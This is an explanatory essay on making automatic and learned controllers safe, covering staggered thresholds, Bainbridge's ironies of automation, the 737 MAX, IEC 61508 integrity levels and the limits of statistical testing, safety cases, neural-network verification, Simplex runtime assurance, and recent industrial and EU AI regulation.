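Giving routers different thresholds can prevent them from all disconnecting at once. If engineers spread the limits evenly between 600,000 and 1,000,000 routes, a surge to 800,000 would disconnect about half the routers, but a surge to 1,100,000 would still disconnect all of them. The routers with the lowest limits would also disconnect more often than necessary, and those with the highest would have the least memory in reserve. Engineers would have to test the whole range of settings. Machines that choose their thresholds or delays at random should record the values so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

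Giving devices different thresholds works best when each action reduces the disturbance, as it does with Germany's solar inverters. In Spain, each disconnection made the overvoltage worse. Different voltage thresholds might have slowed the cascade there and given operators or automatic reactors more time, but they would not have reversed the rise in voltage.

### Gradual action and hidden faults

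A controller can often reduce its output in steps instead of switching off. A router, for example, can keep its session open and refuse further routes. A mistake then does less harm, and the controller can correct it after the next reading. But a partial response may be too weak for a severe danger, and some actions, such as disconnecting a short circuit with a breaker, have no useful halfway point.

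Gradual action can also hide a fault, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Suppose a thermostat has to run a heater 40 per cent of the time to keep a room at 20 °C. If the heater slowly loses half its power, the thermostat runs it 80 per cent of the time and the room stays at 20 °C. The occupants notice nothing until a colder night, when the heater runs constantly and the room still cools.

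Bainbridge therefore wanted controllers to watch for unusual changes in the quantities they control, and to fail obviously. The thermostat could warn the occupants when the heater's running time doubled. A router that refuses routes needs a similar alarm, because it might appear to work normally while some customers can't reach parts of the internet.

### A way to reach a disconnected machine

A controller that disconnects its machine should leave engineers a way to reconnect it. Optus could have avoided sending technicians to 14 sites if it had had a separate control network, perhaps over another company's mobile service.

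The second network costs money, and it helps only if it doesn't depend on the first for power, cables or passwords. Engineers need to use it regularly, or they may discover during an outage that it has stopped working. The second network also gives attackers another way in, and a wrong command sent over it can reach every machine at once. To limit the damage, the network could allow only a few commands, such as restarting a router or restoring its previous settings, and send them to a few machines first.

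### Why human override is not enough

Pilots of the 737 MAX could stop MCAS completely with two cutout switches. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft did so when the same fault occurred on the flight before the crash, and they landed at their destination. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could deal with the fault using existing procedures. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to follow a revised procedure, but the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later.

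In both accidents, the crews had to deal with the moving stabilizer and several other effects of the false reading at once. The FAA afterwards required that safety not depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure.

Bainbridge had described the underlying difficulties 35 years before the first crash. Skills decline when people don't use them, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. In plants under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and generally faces an unusual fault that takes more skill to handle than normal operation does.

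Watching for rare faults is also difficult. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Engineers therefore install alarms, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's alarms failed and its operators did not notice for more than an hour.

Her advice depends on how much time is available:

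- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the controller should do it automatically.
- If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
- If a failure develops a little more slowly, operators can gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.
- If the process can safely run for several minutes, operators can work out what is wrong and shut it down themselves.

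Practice is expensive, and operators need more of it as automation improves, because they intervene less often and gain less experience. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators also have to learn general ways of solving problems.

Removing the override would create a different danger. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing, and software prevents pilots from using them in the air. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that touched down so softly in Moscow in 2012 that its sensors did not register the landing, so the reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to work and increased engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

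An override might have helped the pilots, but it would also let a pilot deploy the reversers in flight by mistake. A clear signal that the reversers had not deployed would avoid this risk, although the pilots would have had only seconds to react to it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, argues that designers too often treat variation in human behaviour as a fault to remove, even though procedures and automation work because people can adapt. They can do so only if they have enough time and accurate information.

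### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better design could prevent all such accidents. In his book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some systems are so complex that nobody can foresee how their parts will interact. If they are also tightly coupled, a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. He concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable and that backups and safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

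Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, and that redundancy has limits. But they argue that he was wrong to treat these properties as fixed features of whole industries. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Refineries and mines, which he placed lower on his scale, have had many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed.

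They also point out that redundancy is only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can remove a hazard, such as by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or simplify the design. They can also loosen the coupling between parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors, limits how the sectors interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

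The accident rates are good evidence against Perrow's ranking of industries, but weaker evidence against his main claim, because an accident can be inevitable and still be rare. The claim is also hard to test, since it doesn't predict how many accidents to expect.

Leveson's argument that coupling depends partly on design is more useful, and the Optus outage supports it. The internet did not require 90 routers to accept the same surge with the same kind of limit. Engineers have less freedom with a power grid, where generators must turn in step and a disturbance can cross a region in seconds, but they can still choose relay settings and where to install automatic reactors.

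Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosening the coupling has a drawback. Spacing aircraft farther apart gives air traffic controllers more time to correct a mistake, but fewer aircraft can land in an hour.

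## How to show that a controller is safe, including a learned one

A designer who has chosen sensible sensors, thresholds and limits still has to convince regulators and customers that the controller is safe enough. Engineers can assess a simple circuit using the failure records of its parts. Software is harder to assess, and nobody yet has a complete method for controllers trained on data.

### Safety integrity levels

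The main international standard for protective functions is IEC 61508. Ladkin (2008) explains that Britain's safety regulator uses it to judge whether a company has reduced a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a protective function may fail dangerously. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor maker, lists the limits for its customers:

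| Level | If the function is needed at most once a year | If it is needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 failure in 10 demands | 1 failure in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and a SIL 2 function is supposed to open a relief valve each time. If the function fails one time in 100, the tank will burst about once in 1,000 years.

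The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers add up the parts' hourly rates of dangerous failure. If the sensor has 4 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, the computer 1 and the valve 3, the total is 8, which meets SIL 2. If the valve failed twice as often, the total would be 11, and the function would only reach SIL 1.

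The standard classes a missed trip as a dangerous failure, because it prevents the function from working when someone needs it, and a false trip as a safe failure. This suits a factory press, which harms nobody when it stops, but it fits the Optus routers poorly because their disconnection was the accident.

### Why testing cannot reach the higher levels

The obvious way to show that a controller meets a level is to run it and count the failures. Suppose its true failure rate is λ per hour and it runs for N hours. The chance that it never fails in that time is

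e^(−λN)

When λN equals 3, this chance is about 5 per cent. So if a controller has run for N hours without failing, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/N. To show fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours, the limit for SIL 1, they need 300,000 hours without a failure. That takes 34 years for one controller running day and night, or about four months for 100 of them. The limit for SIL 4 is one failure in 100 million hours, so they need 300 million hours without a failure, which takes about 34,000 years for one controller or 34 years for 1,000.

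One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the test would have to be more than 50% longer to reach the original bound. If the engineers correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking they have to restart the test from zero.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two ways around this problem. One is to extrapolate from how much earlier bug fixes reduced the failure rate. In an experiment they cite, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight once they had removed 23 bugs. But the last of these bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000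 years of testing.

The other way is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote, as engineers do with sensors. If three versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that proving independence for a very reliable system would take at least as much testing as the system itself.

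Their argument has an exception for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a modest 32-core computer could test every possible input of some controllers within a day. Its example takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals, which gives 2^27, or about 134 million, possible inputs. Many thermostats are about this simple. The number grows quickly if the controller also remembers past readings, as the dip counters in Virginia's data centres do. A camera image of only 100 by 100 grey pixels has 80,000 bits, so nobody could test every possible image.

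Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim for software on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but elsewhere concedes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In practice the standard relies heavily on prescribed development methods, which become stricter at each higher level. A SIL 4 label is therefore much stronger evidence of how carefully people built the software than of how often it will fail.

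### Accidents in which nothing broke

Even a correctly measured failure rate leaves out accidents like those involving the Sammis-Star line and the Cruise robotaxi, in which the controllers worked as specified.

For road vehicles, a separate standard deals with this gap. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers what engineers call the safety of the intended functionality: dangers that remain when every part works as designed. Developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness of the design into dangerous behaviour. For automatic emergency braking, the work might go like this:

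1. The developers describe what the system should do and on which roads.
2. They list its weaknesses, such as a radar that measures height poorly.
3. They look for conditions that expose each weakness, such as an overpass at the top of a slope. STPA is one method for this.
4. They change the design or restrict its use, for example by requiring the camera to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard.
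5. They test the known conditions again, then drive and simulate widely to find conditions that nobody has listed.

The last step has no natural end, but the 3/N rule helps estimate how often undiscovered triggering conditions could still occur. If test cars have driven a million kilometres since the last new one turned up, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that unknown ones occur fewer than three times per million kilometres. A million customers who each drive 15,000 kilometres a year could still meet them up to 45,000 times a year. The rule also assumes that the test roads resemble the customers' roads, so a million kilometres in Arizona provide almost no information about driving in snow.

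### The safety case

No single test or calculation can show that a controller is safe, so developers in many industries combine their evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Each claim in the argument is supported by narrower claims or by evidence.

The maker of a warehouse forklift that brakes automatically for people might claim that it will not seriously injure anyone on foot. This depends on the camera detecting people, the brakes stopping the forklift in time, and the floor being as dry as it was in the brake tests. The maker might support the claim about the camera with 50,000 test images. A reviewer could then ask how many show a person half hidden by boxes. If none do, the argument has a gap, even if the forklift passed every test.

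UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, applies this approach to autonomous vehicles and other machines that work without human supervision. It has long lists of hazards and errors that the safety case must address, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. Developers must also define measurements that would show, once the machine is in use, that an assumption was wrong. For example, a forklift maker could count how often drivers brake before the automatic system does.

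The company selling a machine usually writes the safety case for it, and has every reason to look for supporting evidence. Independent assessors help only if they have the time and data to look for evidence against it. But when the argument is written down, outsiders can at least see what the company assumed. At Optus, a safety case might have exposed the reliance on spare routers with the same limits as the main ones.

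### What changes when a controller learns from data

It is harder to show that a neural network is safe, because it can give a confident answer to an input unlike anything in its training data and has no written rule for a reviewer to read. An engineer can find the number 75 in a relay's settings and ask why it isn't 60, but a network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, most of which mean nothing on their own.

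Retraining can change all of these numbers. Suppose the old version of a network misclassifies 10 of 10,000 test images and the new version only 5. The new version is better on average, but its 5 errors may all be on images that the old one got right. The old version's years of safe operation are therefore weak evidence that the new one is safe, and the 3/N calculation has to start again.

A network can also become less accurate without any retraining, because the world around it changes. Engineers call this drift. For example, a forklift's network that learned to recognise workers in orange vests may fail to recognise them after the company switches to blue ones.

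ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) from December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS faster than a full standard. This one extends the existing vehicle standards, including ISO 21448, to learned components. Developers have to specify what the training data must contain, check the data for gaps, build a safety argument for the trained model, and monitor it after release. Like UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 describes the work to do but doesn't set an acceptable error rate, which developers have to justify in their own argument.

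### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input in a given range, instead of testing a sample of inputs. A simple proof works with intervals. Suppose one unit of a neural network calculates 2x − 3y, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The result must lie between −3 and 2. If the network turns negative results into zero, as many do, the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The verification program uses this range to calculate the ranges for the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the final output. If every value in the final range is safe, the proof is complete.

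The ranges usually become too wide, because the program treats values that depend on each other as if they could vary independently. It can narrow the ranges by treating a unit's negative and positive results as separate cases. But each unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units can produce up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs rule out most of these cases in large groups. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of networks this size that they had trained to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Networks that interpret camera images are thousands of times larger.

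Nine years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach. One reason is their size. Another is that nobody has a formula for all images that contain a pedestrian, whereas engineers can write a rule such as "never turn towards an aircraft on your left" as a formula. Engineers can prove that slightly brightening one photograph won't change the network's answer, but they learn little from this about how the network will respond to a different pedestrian.

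Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation*, long before modern neural networks, that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system for it. For a learned controller, this means keeping the part that needs proof small and separate from the network.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A controller could also check whether an input resembles its training data and treat its own answer as unreliable if it doesn't. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and rejects those that score above a threshold the designer chooses. Researchers often report how many familiar inputs a detector wrongly rejects when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

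Suppose the detector wrongly rejects 5 per cent of familiar images, and the forklift's camera takes ten images a second. The detector will wrongly reject about one image every two seconds, or 14,400 in an eight-hour shift of 288,000 images. If one image in 100,000 is truly unfamiliar, the camera will take about three of them per shift. To reduce false rejections to one per shift, the designer needs an error rate of about 3.5 in a million, and the threshold required to achieve that may let most of the unfamiliar images through.

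Requiring several rejections in a row would help little, because consecutive images are nearly identical. The detector also measures only how familiar an image is, which doesn't determine whether the network is right about it. The detector is useful only if the forklift can do something safe after a rejection.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers who cannot prove a learned controller safe can also pair it with a simpler backup that they can prove safe, an approach called runtime assurance. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of them operates the machine.

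Suppose a learned controller drives the forklift, and the safe controller can only brake. If v is the speed, a the deceleration and t the delay before the brakes work, the forklift needs this distance to stop:

v × t + v² / 2a

At 3 metres per second, with a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, this is 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 metres. Whenever the gap to the nearest obstacle is larger than that, the safe controller can prevent a collision. The set of all such combinations of speed and gap is the safe region, and the monitor keeps the forklift inside it:

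1. Ten times a second, the learned controller proposes an action, such as driving on at the same speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the forklift will be at the next check if it allows this. With a gap of 2.5 metres now, the next gap will be 2.2 metres.
3. The forklift will still be able to stop from there, so the monitor allows the action.
4. A tenth of a second later, the learned controller again proposes to drive on. This would reduce the gap to 1.9 metres, which is too short.
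5. The monitor hands control to the safe controller, which brakes immediately. The forklift stops 10 centimetres from the obstacle.
6. The learned controller regains control only when the forklift is well inside the safe region. Without this hysteresis, the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

The proof covers only the stopping distance and the monitor's comparison, both of which fit on a page. If the assumptions hold, the forklift will stop in time whatever mistake the learned controller makes, even if that controller has millions of parameters.

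This protection limits what the learned controller can do. If the engineers allow for a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the stopping distance rises to 3.6 metres, and the forklift will brake early even on dry floors. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system calculates the safe region for the current conditions and chooses among several safe controllers. It kept a robot safe when they introduced faults, and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples. Such tests cover only the faults that researchers think of, so they don't provide a failure rate.

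Another design, the safety filter, adjusts a dangerous command just enough to make it safe, rather than switching controllers. This preserves more of the learned controller's performance, but the filter must solve an optimisation problem while the machine is moving. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can also cause chattering.

### What runtime assurance assumes

The monitor needs an accurate distance to the obstacle. If the forklift's sensors miss a person, the monitor will use the larger distance to the wall behind and let the forklift drive on. When the sensing depends on a neural network, the safety proof again depends on a component that nobody could verify. A second copy of the network would help little, because learned components tend to share faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. That paper therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception, where a learned system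 and a safety system cooperate. On the forklift, a laser scanner could measure the distance to anything solid without recognising it.

The calculation also assumes that nothing appears inside the stopping distance. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead, a forklift travelling at 3 metres per second will hit them whichever controller it uses. The engineers would have to limit its speed beside shelves to about 2.4 metres per second.

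Finally, the controller needs a safe fallback. A forklift can safely stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and some of Waymo's cars blocked fire engines when they stopped. A proof that one machine can fall back safely also doesn't cover what happens when a thousand do so at once.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing monitors check for immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. A delivery robot could make a series of safe detours and then run out of battery on a level crossing. Checking further ahead requires predicting traffic and energy use, and those predictions are harder to prove correct than a stopping distance.

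### Guidance for industrial control

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published advice for operators of power stations, waterworks and similar plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers both safety and protection against attackers. Its firmest recommendation is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can invent plausible but false information.

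The agencies are less strict about smaller models trained for one task. They note that some modern industrial controllers already run such models to detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state. Their advice for learned systems includes the following:

- First ask whether an established technology would do the job.
- Test the system away from the working plant before connecting it.
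- Limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved.
- Set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Record the system's inputs, outputs and decisions, so that investigators can separate them from those of people and other machines.
- Compare its expected false alarms with how often real faults occur.

Such records would have helped investigators in Spain, who could not explain most of the disconnections at 12:33:17. Returning to conventional control is a slower form of runtime assurance, and it works only if operators maintain the old system.

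The advice on human involvement is harder to put into practice. The agencies warn that problems with an active system can escalate before operators notice, and they share Bainbridge's concern about operators losing manual skills. Operators cannot intervene in actions that take milliseconds, so the practical choice for these is between a proven automatic limit and no learned control.

All of this is voluntary. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

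### European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for "high-risk" systems, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Many of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late. It did so in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the new dates for high-risk systems, and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, gives the corrected date for the separate Machinery Regulation.

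| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Machinery has its own row because the Omnibus took it out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on quality management, logs and reporting serious incidents. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

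Trade unions object to the gap. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one. They rightly say that manufacturers currently have no AI-specific duty to keep such a record. But the general safety requirements for machines still apply to the forklift, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out. The Omnibus also didn't remove a protection that workers already had, because the duties for AI in products were not due to start until August 2027 under the original timetable.

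The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely for convenience, efficiency or assisting the user. Automatic braking meant to protect people should therefore remain covered.

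The boundary is less clear for a learned controller that is meant to save energy across many heat pumps but could overload the local grid if it made a mistake. White & Case reads the change as excluding such systems only if their failure creates no health or safety risk. The provider would then have to judge a danger that can't be seen by looking at any one heat pump.

### When a learned controller is worth the uncertainty

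If regulators accepted only controllers with a proven failure rate, cars would not have automatic emergency braking that recognises pedestrians. These systems use a network that learns to recognise most people from examples, because nobody has managed to write rules that describe a person in every posture, outfit and light. Such a system is worth having even if it sometimes brakes for a shadow, because it roughly halves rear-end crashes and prevents some pedestrian crashes.

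The argument for a learned controller is much weaker where a written rule already works. The distance relays' false trips in 2003 came from badly chosen thresholds that engineers could find and change. Replacing such a relay with a network might reduce false trips, but the owner could no longer check the setting on paper. A learned system could instead find patterns and recommend thresholds for engineers to review, without controlling the circuit breaker.

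Between these cases, a company can give the learned controller control in stages. It first runs alongside the existing controller without operating anything, while engineers record what it would have done. A thousand forklifts each working 2,000 hours a year would produce two million hours of records. If these contained no dangerous decision, the 3/N rule would put the rate of such decisions below about 1.5 per million hours, which meets SIL 1 but not SIL 2. The company could then let the learned controller steer and set the speed, while a proven monitor controls the brakes.
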